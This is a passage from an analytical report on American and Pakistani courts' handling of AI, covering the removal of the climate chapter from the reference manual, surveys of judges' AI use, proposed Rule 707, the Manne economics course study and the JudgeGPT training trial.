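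So the questions-first design has held up better in its first year than the facts around it. The parts about error rates, populations and proof of validation should remain useful for a long time, but the parts about purpose and training data already need a supplement for general-purpose models. The Center would not have to wait for a fifth edition to add one, because it can change the online manual at any time. It removed an entire chapter less than six weeks after publication.

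### The removal of the climate chapter

The fourth edition originally included a climate science guide of more than 80 pages. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Center demanding that it withdraw the guide. Eight days later the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that the Center had omitted it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Section of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reported. The Center declined to comment further.

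The attorneys general argued that the guide put the courts on one side of questions that litigants were still disputing, especially "attribution", the science of how far human activity has caused particular changes in the climate. Attribution is at issue in lawsuits that states and cities have brought against energy companies. The guide quoted a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. The attorneys general thought such statements would help plaintiffs win. They also complained that the two authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, came from Columbia University and apparently had not consulted anyone who disagreed with the mainstream view.

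Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, replied that human responsibility for climate change was the only finding they had presented as settled. They had described varying degrees of confidence about particular effects and had taken no position on whether climate change caused the kind of injury that people sue over. They pointed out that acceptance among specialists is one of the *Daubert* factors, so a judge has to know what specialists accept. They found at least 48 American judicial opinions that cited the IPCC, none of which questioned its credibility on climate science. The best-known recent example of expert dissent was a report from a group of five chosen by the Trump administration, which was not peer reviewed. A federal judge ruled in January that the administration had broken the law in forming the group.

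Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the process, saying that an oversight committee of judges and scientists had reviewed the draft, as had a separate group of anonymous judges and scientists. Dozens of contributors to other parts of the manual objected to the removal. Gertner called it outrageous and warned that most judges use the Center's version, so they might never see the chapter even though the National Academies had kept it on their website. In August the National Academies took the chapter down too. They said they were reviewing whether their procedures had been objective enough, and that the review was not about the validity of climate science.

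The critics' one serious point is that a party can't cross-examine a book the judge reads in chambers, as it could an expert witness. If the book is wrong about something that decides the case, the losing side may never get a chance to say so. That is a good reason to consult widely and publish corrections, but it doesn't justify removing 80 pages without identifying an error. It is also hard to believe that the decision was purely scholarly. Four days before the Center gave way, 22 of the attorneys general asked congressional committees to investigate it and consider cutting its funding, according to Wentz and Horton.

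The AI guide stayed in the manual, but litigants could dislike some of its statements just as much. It states that "there is no such thing as a bias-free algorithm". It questions companies' refusal to show courts their software on the grounds that it is a trade secret, and says that courts' own use of software to predict reoffending may be unconstitutional. Vendors of AI systems have money at stake in these issues. Another advantage of the guide's design is that a guide made up mostly of questions is harder to attack than one that states findings, though this could tempt future authors to leave out findings that judges need. David Faigman, dean of a law school in San Francisco, expects the manual itself to become a subject of litigation, with one judge citing its authority and another doubting it.

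### Two orders withdrawn

Judges also have to supervise AI in their own offices. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed mistakes in them. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education, in an order that named plaintiffs who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

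The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who published them that October. An intern had used ChatGPT on the New Jersey opinion, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the Mississippi order. Both drafts had entered the public record before the usual checks, and both judges said they had tightened their procedures.

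The courts' central administration issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025. It allowed judges and staff to use AI, told them to verify its output, cautioned them against delegating core judicial functions to it, and encouraged each court to set its own policy. Misuse of AI tools was still among the main topics at a later meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

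A course for judges on how language models work might not have prevented either mistake, because junior staff used the tools and their work wasn't properly reviewed. Any training would have had to include the interns and clerks too.

### How many judges use AI, and how many get training

The best figures on federal judges come from a survey that researchers at Northwestern University ran with the New York City Bar Association in December 2025. They drew a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, with each type of judge represented in proportion, and 112 replied, a response rate of 22.3% (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*).

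Of those who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly. They mostly used AI for legal research and preferred tools built into legal databases such as Westlaw. According to the legal technology site LawNext, 1.8% (two people) used AI to draft documents that they filed in cases, and the same number said they used it to "make decisions".

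When asked whether court administrators had provided any training on AI, 45.5% of the judges who responded said no and 15.7% didn't know. The other 38.9% remembered being offered training, and 73.8% of them had attended, or about 29% of all who responded. District judges, who preside over federal trials and make most of the *Daubert* rulings, were the least likely to have attended, at 16.7%, compared with 40% of magistrate judges and 36.7% of bankruptcy judges.

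Jaitley and colleagues conclude that there is "unmet demand" for training. They may well be right, but the published results don't show how many judges want it. They base the conclusion on high attendance among judges who remembered being offered training, but that figure may be too high because people tend to remember events they went to. The survey was also about judges' own use of AI, so a session on avoiding invented citations would count as training even if it taught nothing about assessing a face-matching program.

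The low response rate is a bigger problem. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts for chance in which judges were sampled but not for possible differences between the 112 judges who answered and the 390 who didn't. If none of the 390 used AI, the true rate in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but if 40% of them used it, the overall rate would be 45%, and the headline finding that most federal judges use AI would be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that judges with strong opinions about AI were probably more willing to reply. Some judges may also have been reluctant to admit using it.

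In the free-text comments, several judges said they weren't sure how their own staff used AI. One judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo did not exist. About four months after the central guidance encouraged courts to adopt policies, 41.7% of the judges still had no official policy for their chambers, counting those who discouraged AI without forbidding it.

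*Judicial use of generative AI*, a smaller study published by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), draws on hour-long interviews, held in October and November 2025, with 13 state and federal judges from ten states. The judges were enthusiasts who all used generative AI, but they all insisted that a judge must make the final decision. They valued it mainly for saving time on routine work, and they worried about invented cases, confidentiality, and young lawyers who might never learn basic skills.

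The interviewers chose these judges because they were early adopters, so we can infer little from their unanimity about other US judges. Another reason to be cautious about the judges' enthusiasm is that the Center's partner in the project, the Thomson Reuters Institute, belongs to the company that sells Westlaw. The interviews are most useful as a list of what careful users do and fear, but they can't show whether those users had good training or whether it helped.

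State courts hear most American cases, and their training rules vary. New York has gone further than most. The interim AI policy its court system adopted in October 2025 requires AI training for judges as well as staff. The policy governs their own use of AI, so it has the same gap as the rules for lawyers. A judge could complete the training and still be unable to tell a good validation study from a bad one. In *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, Sawicki (June 2026) reported that training and regulation elsewhere "remain scattershot".

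This evidence covers only attendance and opinion. To find out whether teaching changes rulings, researchers would have to compare the decisions of judges who were taught with those of judges who weren't, as they have done for an economics course that many federal judges took.

### Proposed Rule 707

If judges can't count on training, a rule could at least require them to examine AI evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would do this for AI output that a party offers without an expert. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence and was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

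Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. Some thought courts had no real problem yet and should wait to see how AI developed. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that prosecutors and other parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters agreed that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

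They also disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert. Requiring one in every case would give the judge someone to question, but it would add expense even where good independent tests had already shown that a system was accurate. In May 2026 the committee settled on a compromise. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to warn the other side in advance.

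The revised draft would require more of judges than the four requirements in its text suggest. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain a system's reasoning, which is true to some degree of most modern AI, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has failed to prove reliability. That party can still succeed by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. Many decisions would therefore depend on whether the judge can evaluate a validation study. The judge would also have to consider whether the opponent had received enough information about how the system works, and whether to warn jurors that a machine's output can be wrong.

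The draft's definition of AI shows how hard it is to define a technology that keeps changing. It comes from a US law passed in 2020 and covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". It doesn't mention generated text or images, which have since become the most familiar products of AI. A judge could probably treat a chatbot's answer as a prediction, but lawyers would dispute that.

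The committee has drafted a separate rule for deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications made with AI, and is keeping it in reserve. Under this rule, 901(c), a party claiming that a video was fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee saw no need to act yet, partly because only 15 respondents to a Federal Judicial Center survey of judges had reported dealing with deepfake issues.

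Because rulemaking is slow, it is sensible to prepare a rule before the problem becomes common. The committee seems optimistic in hoping that this one would be ready to go "without delay", since it has not yet published the draft for comment. Even the revised Rule 707 would need a second round of comment, though its changes are much smaller than a new rule. The low number of reports is also weak reassurance, because a judge who failed to recognize a deepfake would not have reported it.

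The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to examine whether either rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers. The project now seems closer to being shelved than adopted. Law360 describes it as held up by concern about the burden on litigators, slow rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Bloomberg Law suggested in May that waiting might at least show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule.

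While they wait, judges can still exclude unreliable or misleading evidence under the existing rules, and can appoint an expert when the parties' experts are not enough. They can also use the questions in the draft note. But a judge who has never learned why validation matters is unlikely to look for those questions, and the lawyer offering the evidence has no reason to raise them.

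## The economics course that changed how US judges ruled

Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of US federal judges took a short, intensive course called the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. Researchers have compared the same judges' rulings before and after they attended, so there is unusually good evidence of how the course affected their decisions. Corporations that regularly appeared in the federal courts provided part of its funding, which raises the question of who should fund courses that teach judges about AI.

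### Two weeks by the beach

Henry Manne, an early promoter of the economic analysis of law, organized the course through the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University. It lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Classes ran six days a week, starting at 9 a.m. and sometimes finishing after 10 p.m. The judges studied supply and demand, monopoly, property rights, regulation, the economics of contracts and accidents, and some basic statistics. Their teachers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and his liberal rival Paul Samuelson.

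The center paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. Its money came largely from pro-business foundations and companies such as Exxon, Ford and Pfizer. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven large corporations with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust (the law on monopolies, cartels and mergers), and that each gave $10,000. The Washington Post counted 105 corporate donors in 1980. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they hadn't known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*.

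Judges appointed by both parties attended and praised the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, took two of Manne's seminars and thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Henry Butler, who later directed the course, used to tell judges in his closing remarks that if they were doing their jobs right, it should not change many of their results.

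### Comparing judges with themselves

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. They linked attendance records to appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and to about a million criminal sentencing decisions by trial judges from 1992 to 2003.

A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. The study therefore looks only at judges who attended at some point, and estimates this equation:

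outcome = judge's own level + court's level that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

γ is the average change after the course. Suppose one judge attends in 1978 and a colleague on the same court attends in 1982. If the first judge's share of votes against regulators rises from 50% to 65% after 1978, while the colleague's rises from 50% to 52% over the same period, the estimated effect is 13 percentage points. Courts assign most cases at random, so the two judges should have faced a similar mix of cases.

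This comparison could still be misleading if judges signed up because their views were already changing. The admissions process reduced that risk. The organizers invited all federal judges and admitted them in the order they applied. Until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, and later applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, but the appointing party did not predict when a judge went. Judges still chose when to apply, so the timing was not fully random.

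The design also cannot show how judges who never applied would have reacted, and it captures only short-run effects because the comparison judges eventually take the course too.

### What changed after the course

Ash and colleagues measured economic language by starting with terms typical of the field, such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". They used software to find words that appear in similar contexts, then calculated how close each opinion's vocabulary was to that group. Their October 2024 manuscript, which has the same abstract as the published article, gives the following estimates for the years around attendance. The 95% ranges are calculated from its standard errors.

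| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Appeals judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | 2.6 to 28.8 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | +30.4 points | 4.9 to 55.9 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +5.9 points | −8.6 to 20.4 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6.1 points | 0.6 to 11.6 |
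| Length of sentence | +19.6% | −0.1% to 43% |

These are large effects for a course of two or three weeks. The change in language was statistically detectable for three years and the change in imprisonment for about two, although both estimates stayed positive for longer. Later contact with the center may also have contributed, because it kept sending judges material and inviting them to other events, and some of them went on to its advanced courses.

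The ranges are wide because the estimates use far fewer decisions than the headline totals. The agency result depends on 2,639 votes, and the 30-point figure on only 800 hand-labelled votes. In three of the four main versions of the agency analysis, the judges' voting was already shifting relative to their colleagues' in the three years before they attended the course. That pattern disappears under small changes to the method, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may have been turning against regulators already. Judges in the data also voted against the agencies 87% of the time on average. That leaves little room for a rise of 16 points, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

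The main analysis gives each year of a judge's rulings equal weight, however many cases the judge heard that year. If every case counts equally instead, the results for language and agency votes do not hold, although the result for imprisonment does.

The study found little evidence that the course changed rulings on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money. There were only about 100 antitrust cases in the years around the judges' attendance. Most estimates pointed towards more lenient enforcement, but few were distinguishable from zero.

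Imprisonment rose by 8.0 points for non-drug crimes and 4.7 points for drug crimes, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Ash and colleagues link the difference to the influence of teachers like Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs. But the two estimates are only about three points apart, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

In 2018, The Intercept reported from an early draft that judges who had not taken the course picked up its language from colleagues who had. The later manuscript finds little evidence of this, as having more trained colleagues made no detectable difference to a judge's language or votes. Trained judges could still influence others through precedent, since later appeals court cases cited their opinions more than 300,000 times.

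Ash and colleagues also calculate that the course could explain 10% of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their most cautious estimate of the effect, 5 points, by the 40% of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the standard error of the 5-point estimate is 7 points, so the true share could be nothing or more than a third.

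### Knowledge or a school of thought

Unlike the medical trials that Cochrane reviewed, the Manne study had no recommended practice to measure people against, because there is no agreed list of cases in which a judge should have ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency. The study measures which way judges moved, and a more conservative ruling may be more or less accurate.

The judges may have learned something true. Regulation has costs, and a judge who has never thought about who bears them may uphold a rule too readily. If untrained judges mostly erred in one direction, correcting their errors would move their rulings in the other, so a one-sided shift doesn't prove that the course was biased. District Judge Robert Carter, who identified as a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he still came away convinced that social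 good has a cost that judges should weigh. Ash and colleagues say that the course stayed within the bounds of economics as a discipline.

A course can be accurate in every lecture and still be slanted by its choice of topics and teachers. George Priest, a regular instructor, said that the program wasn't very balanced, that the liberal economists had to stick to topics unfamiliar to them, and that a liberal economist who teaches supply and demand "is hardly dangerous". Judges seem to have absorbed the concepts more than the technical skills. After the course they used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less. Later judges also did not cite the attendees' opinions more often, as they might have if those opinions had become more useful.

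The sentencing result is the hardest to explain as simple learning. The curriculum did not emphasize criminal law, and economics doesn't clearly favour longer sentences. Harsher punishment may deter crime, but prison is expensive for taxpayers and families, and prisoners lose years of productive work. Gary Becker's economic theory of crime suggested greater use of fines, which federal judges had limited power to impose. Ash and colleagues could not predict whether judges would give longer or shorter sentences. More recent research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime better than severe punishment. If so, some defendants went to prison partly because of a theory that economists later qualified.

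A second reason for caution about any one-off course is that its content can become outdated. Judges took this course in the 1970s or 1980s and stayed on the bench for decades, while economics became more empirical and economists paid more attention to how people actually behave. Naidu told The Intercept that a course taught in 2018 would have given judges a different view of policy.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Ash and colleagues suggest that the rigour of economics made the course persuasive, because experienced judges would have seen through an obvious sales pitch. On this view, good teaching and effective advocacy are hard to separate, and a sponsor who wants to influence judges has good reason to hire excellent teachers.

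### Did trained judges make fewer mistakes?

An earlier study, *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011), came closer to measuring accuracy. It examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, 97 of them by judges who had already taken basic economics training at the Law and Economics Center. Its main measure was whether a party appealed. Companies in antitrust cases usually hire economists, who can tell them whether the judge got the economics wrong. Appeals cost money, so fewer appeals should mean fewer apparent mistakes.

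Parties appealed 22.7% of the decisions by trained judges and 35.5% of those by untrained judges. Much of that gap comes from 73 decisions by administrative judges in proceedings of the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator. None of those judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions, probably because the procedure was different. Without those decisions, the untrained rate falls to about 28%, and the remaining gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

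Baye and Wright then separated simple cases from complex ones. They counted a case as complex if the decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression", "econometrics" or "expert witness". In their analysis of ordinary federal trial judges, which adjusts for the type of case, the plaintiff and the region, training had different results in the two groups:

- **Simple cases:** decisions by trained judges were about 9.5 points less likely to be appealed. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time.
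- **Complex cases:** training had no detectable effect. The estimate was 8 points in the wrong direction, but too imprecise to mean much.

This pattern is plausible because a basic course might help a judge see why a price cut can be good for consumers, but it won't prepare the judge to choose between rival statistical models. Baye and Wright conclude that complex cases may need more advanced training or court-appointed experts. They also found that having handled more antitrust cases made little difference, which suggests that judges may not learn about AI simply by hearing cases about it.

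The evidence is weaker than the later study's. Baye and Wright compare different judges with one another, and those who sign up for economics courses may be more diligent to begin with. They adjust for political party, experience and advanced degrees, but not for diligence. Wright also worked at George Mason, the university whose center ran the training. Reversals by a higher court would be a more direct sign of error, but the numbers are tiny. Higher courts reversed three of the 22 appealed decisions by trained judges (13.6%), compared with 23.7% for untrained judges.

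A deeper problem with using appeals to measure accuracy is that some appeals judges had also taken the Manne course. By the late 1990s, about half of appeals court cases had one of these judges on the panel. A losing party might not appeal a decision written in terms the panel was likely to find convincing. Fewer appeals could then mean that trial and appeals judges shared an outlook, whether or not it was correct.

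### What this means for AI courses

The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan tested AI training for judges more directly, but the Manne course shows why it matters who teaches and who pays. A company that sells face-matching software could fund a course that accurately describes how well such software performs but says little about blurred images or unrepresentative test data. Lawyers who sue such companies could fund an equally accurate course that mostly covers failures. Judges might leave the first course more inclined to admit AI evidence and the second more inclined to exclude it, without getting any better at telling good evidence from bad.

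Counting rulings would not reveal the difference. Imagine judges who see 100 reliable pieces of AI evidence and 100 unreliable ones:

| | Reliable evidence admitted | Unreliable evidence admitted | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| After a good course | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| After a slanted course | 85 | 75 | 160 |

Researchers who recorded only the totals would conclude that the good course hardly mattered and the slanted one had a big effect. To evaluate an AI course properly, they would need test cases in which they already knew whether the evidence was reliable.

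### Who pays for judges' courses now

The economics institute still runs, but it has been shortened to about a week. U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026), the official register, shows that George Mason also offers judges talks on AI. Daniel Chen, a co-author of the Manne study, spoke at an event in Chicago in August 2024 on whether AI can help courts be fair. A colloquium in Florida in November 2025 included a talk on language models and the common law. The Mason Judicial Education Program's *Upcoming Events* page lists a four-day workshop for judges in April 2027 on AI, economics, law and national security.

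Other universities teach the subject too. Duke's 2024 master's programme for judges included a course on AI, neuroscience and the law, with the Duke Endowment, a charitable foundation, as its listed funder. Duquesne University's online course series, *AI and the Courts*, includes a two-hour session this December on using AI to write opinions.

The entries for these George Mason and Duke programmes list no AI company as a funder. That is only mildly reassuring, because the disclosure rules do not always require a provider to name the original donors. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' governing body, set out these rules in its 2006 policy *Privately Funded Educational Seminars*. They apply when a private organization or a university offers a federal judge travel, food or lodging worth more than a threshold, which is currently $525 according to U.S. Courts. The provider must publish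 the topics, speakers and sources of support. The judge must check that it has done so before accepting, and must report attending within 30 days of the event.

The provider must list every donor who gave money specifically for the seminar or for educating judges in general. If the money came from general revenue or from gifts raised for other purposes, the provider may list only itself. George Mason lists one funder for its seminars on AI, the George Mason University Foundation. This may be proper, but a lawyer who looks up the seminar can't tell whether the foundation's donors include a technology company.

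The rules have other gaps. They exempt bar associations, judges' associations and the National Judicial College, a large training provider. A free online course would not normally trigger the rules, even if an AI developer had designed it, because it involves no travel or hotel.

The Judicial Conference acknowledges the concern that sponsors may later appear before the judges they have taught. It chose disclosure over restrictions because it thinks nobody should limit judges' access to knowledge, and because the Federal Judicial Center will probably never have the resources to meet every judge's needs. That choice is reasonable, especially since the removal of the climate chapter showed that official teaching can also come under political pressure. But the published details are only names, titles and dates. An outsider would also need the slides and reading lists to judge whether an AI course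 was balanced, and the policy does not require providers to publish them.

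## The trial of AI training for judges in Pakistan

In Pakistan, researchers could randomly assign judges to different AI courses, whereas the Manne study relied on old attendance records because nobody had set up that course as an experiment. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. They gave most of them an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and varied the training that came with it. Elliott Ash, who also worked on the Manne study, gave the lectures.

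Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024. The judiciary became interested in AI largely because of this backlog. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT.

### The tool and the two courses

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search finds the ten most relevant passages in a library of 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes, and the software adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer, with footnotes that the judge can open to read the source. Its hidden instructions are to cite only cases from the library. This makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a real one, and the search can miss a ruling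 that uses different words from the question.

The judges fell into three arms:

- **Tool and targeted training:** 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it.
- **Tool and general training:** 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on technology and law.
- **General training only:** 182 judges took the technology and law course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The targeted course had six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, held on Zoom in the evening after the courts closed. Judges also did five home assignments that required AI, and a final project. They practised research, summarizing and drafting, and repeatedly checked the output against its sources. The course recommended editing and summarizing as valuable, low-risk uses. It warned against asking open legal questions that were not tied to a particular law or precedent, because the model was more likely to invent the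 answer.

The general course was the same length and also had assignments. It covered legal research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but didn't teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Judges who completed either course earned a certificate, and the organizers promised the most engaged 1% an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of those enrolled handed in at least one assignment.

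### How much the judges used it

The platform recorded every login and prompt (a question or instruction typed into the chatbot), so the usage figures don't depend on judges' memories. In the forty weeks after getting access, judges who took the targeted course logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who took the general course logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Mehmood and colleagues describe the difference as fourfold.

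The main regression gives a much bigger gap, of 212 prompts against 25, but probably in part because the groups had access for different lengths of time. Its averages imply a total of about 72,500 logins, close to the number the platform had recorded by the end of April 2025, which suggests that it counts usage up to then. By that point the first judges had had JudgeGPT for up to 14 months and the judges with general training for three at most, so the 40-week comparison is fairer. Some of the early usage was homework, but that can't explain the whole gap, which kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures.

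The comparison between the courses also ends at forty weeks. Monthly figures for the whole platform cover 27 months and show a steep decline in use. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once. In May 2026, only 234 of 1,531 did, and those who remained sent about 14 prompts each that month, down from 38. Judges may have lost interest or moved to newer commercial chatbots, but the figures don't show which. They also aren't broken down by trial arm, so they can't show whether the targeted course still made a difference after two years.

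The researchers used a language model to sort judges' JudgeGPT prompts into categories. On average, open legal questions made up about 40% of a judge's use, improving existing text 17% and writing new text 15%. Judges who had taken the targeted course, as their teachers had advised, did more editing and summarizing and asked fewer open questions than those who had taken the general course. This comparison covers only judges who used the tool, and the two courses may have led different kinds of judges to use it. Still, the differences match the syllabus so closely that the teaching probably caused at least some of them.

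About a fifth of the time, the judges left important decisions to JudgeGPT by asking it to decide a case, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One prompt asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

### How the judges were assigned

All the judges in the trial had volunteered, so the results may not carry over to judges who would attend only if required. *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the researchers' analysis plan, describes two separate random draws. In February 2024, the researchers divided 979 volunteers into a group that would start at once and a group that would start in September. News of the tool then attracted 580 more judges, and in October the researchers divided them among all three arms.

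| Judges | Random draw | Course | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | February 2024 | March–April 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 492 | February 2024 | September–October 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 218 | October 2024 | February–April 2025 | Yes | Targeted |
| 180 | October 2024 | February–April 2025 | Yes | General |
| 182 | October 2024 | February–April 2025 | No | General |

Only the last three groups came from the same draw. Of the 1,197 judges with targeted training, 979 had signed up before the tool became popular, and they differed somewhat from the later volunteers. For example, they were more confident in their legal research and used online legal resources more.

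Overall, assignment to the tool and targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least weekly by 13 percentage points, from 55% in the control arm. But when Mehmood and colleagues counted only the 218 judges from the second draw, the estimated effect of using the tool after targeted training was 7.7 points, barely more than the 6.8 points for general training. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

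The paper does not report the login records separately for these groups. Targeted training probably did increase use of JudgeGPT, though the exact size of the increase is less certain. Modest differences between early and late volunteers would not easily explain a threefold gap in logins.

### From judges to districts

The figure that attracted most attention was 1,848 more resolved cases a year in a district with median exposure to the training, a rise of 6.3%. The researchers could not measure this judge by judge, because Pakistan's official statistics count cases by district. They therefore compared 118 districts over the years 2021 to 2024, using this equation:

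cases resolved = district's own level + national level that year + β × (share of judges trained in March 2024) × (1 in 2024, 0 before) + controls + error

They estimated β at 9,239 cases. In the median district, about 20% of the judges were in the first group, which implies 0.2 × 9,239 = 1,848 extra cases resolved. Dividing that by the 29,201 cases the average district resolved a year gives the 6.3%. But a few huge districts pull up that average. The median district resolved only 11,731 cases, so an extra 1,848 there would be a rise of nearly 16%.

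Random assignment supports this comparison much less than it supports the usage figures. It determined which volunteers were trained first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. If half the judges in one district signed up and a tenth in another, the trained shares would be about 25% and 5%, and the difference would reflect local enthusiasm. Enthusiastic districts might have been speeding up anyway. The analysis adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers. Districts with more trained judges looked similar to others in caseload and staffing before the training, which is somewhat reassuring.

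The statistics also end in December 2024, two months before anyone took the general course, so they can't show that targeted training cleared more cases than access alone would have. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reported that most of the gains disappear without the training. That fairly summarizes the usage figures, but nobody has measured whether it is true of the number of cases cleared.

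The exposure measure also has a problem. Mehmood and colleagues define it as a share of judges, which cannot exceed 1, but their summary statistics give it an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The summary table may contain a mistake, but if the regression used those values, a few districts with impossible shares could account for the result. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead, the estimate remained positive, but in the fullest version it was only borderline statistically significant.

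The implied effect on each judge is hard to believe. For their cost calculation, the researchers work out that a judge with JudgeGPT resolves 38.5 more cases a month than the usual 115, a gain of a third. From March to August 2024, when only the first group had the tool, those judges averaged about ten conversations with it a month, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. The official totals are also very volatile. Pakistani trial courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. JudgeGPT may have helped courts clear more cases, but the 6.3% estimate deserves little weight. The claim that each dollar spent on the tool saved $38.50 deserves even less, since it depends on the same estimate and leaves out the labour costs of building and maintaining the system.

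Appeals fell slightly, with an estimated drop at median exposure of less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, compared with an average of about 19. Mehmood and colleagues treat this as suggestive. It is mild evidence against a large increase in careless rulings, but it covers only appeals heard within the trial courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.

### Opinions graded by a language model

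The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions judges wrote before and after the courses. They used GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, to compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge on clarity, facts and legal reasoning, without indicating which came first. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 42% for the control arm.

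Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This agreement doesn't show that the model judges legal quality accurately, because all three could have favored fluent English. That is a real concern because judges with the tool also submitted opinions containing more AI-written text.

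The comparison also seems to rest on very few judges outside the targeted arm. The quality analysis covers 259 judges, and a balance check on a subsample of 286 who responded after the courses includes only 16 from the control arm and five who had the tool with general training. If these are largely the same people, the results provide almost no evidence about how access to the tool without targeted training affects judges' writing. Even for targeted training, a test designed for this kind of weak data could not rule out zero effect. The researchers found no sign of worse opinions, but only in a small sample that was self-selected, since judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course.

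### Using AI and judging AI

The trial, like the surveys of American judges, covered judges' use of AI in their own work. It did not measure whether judges could evaluate a system that someone else built and may want to defend.

The two skills overlap a little. A judge who has caught a chatbot inventing a case will probably be more suspicious when a party offers an AI-written summary as evidence. But the researchers did not report how often judges checked JudgeGPT's answers against the footnotes, or test what the judges had learned about how AI fails. Judges with the tool became more supportive of using AI in their work, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, whichever course they had taken. That could make them worse at overseeing AI if they did not also get better at judging it.

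The trial's placebo was a general course that covered machine learning and the biases of AI, although this was the training closest to what an overseer needs. Every judge in the two comparison arms took the course and no arm went without training, so the trial can't show whether it taught anyone to evaluate an AI system.

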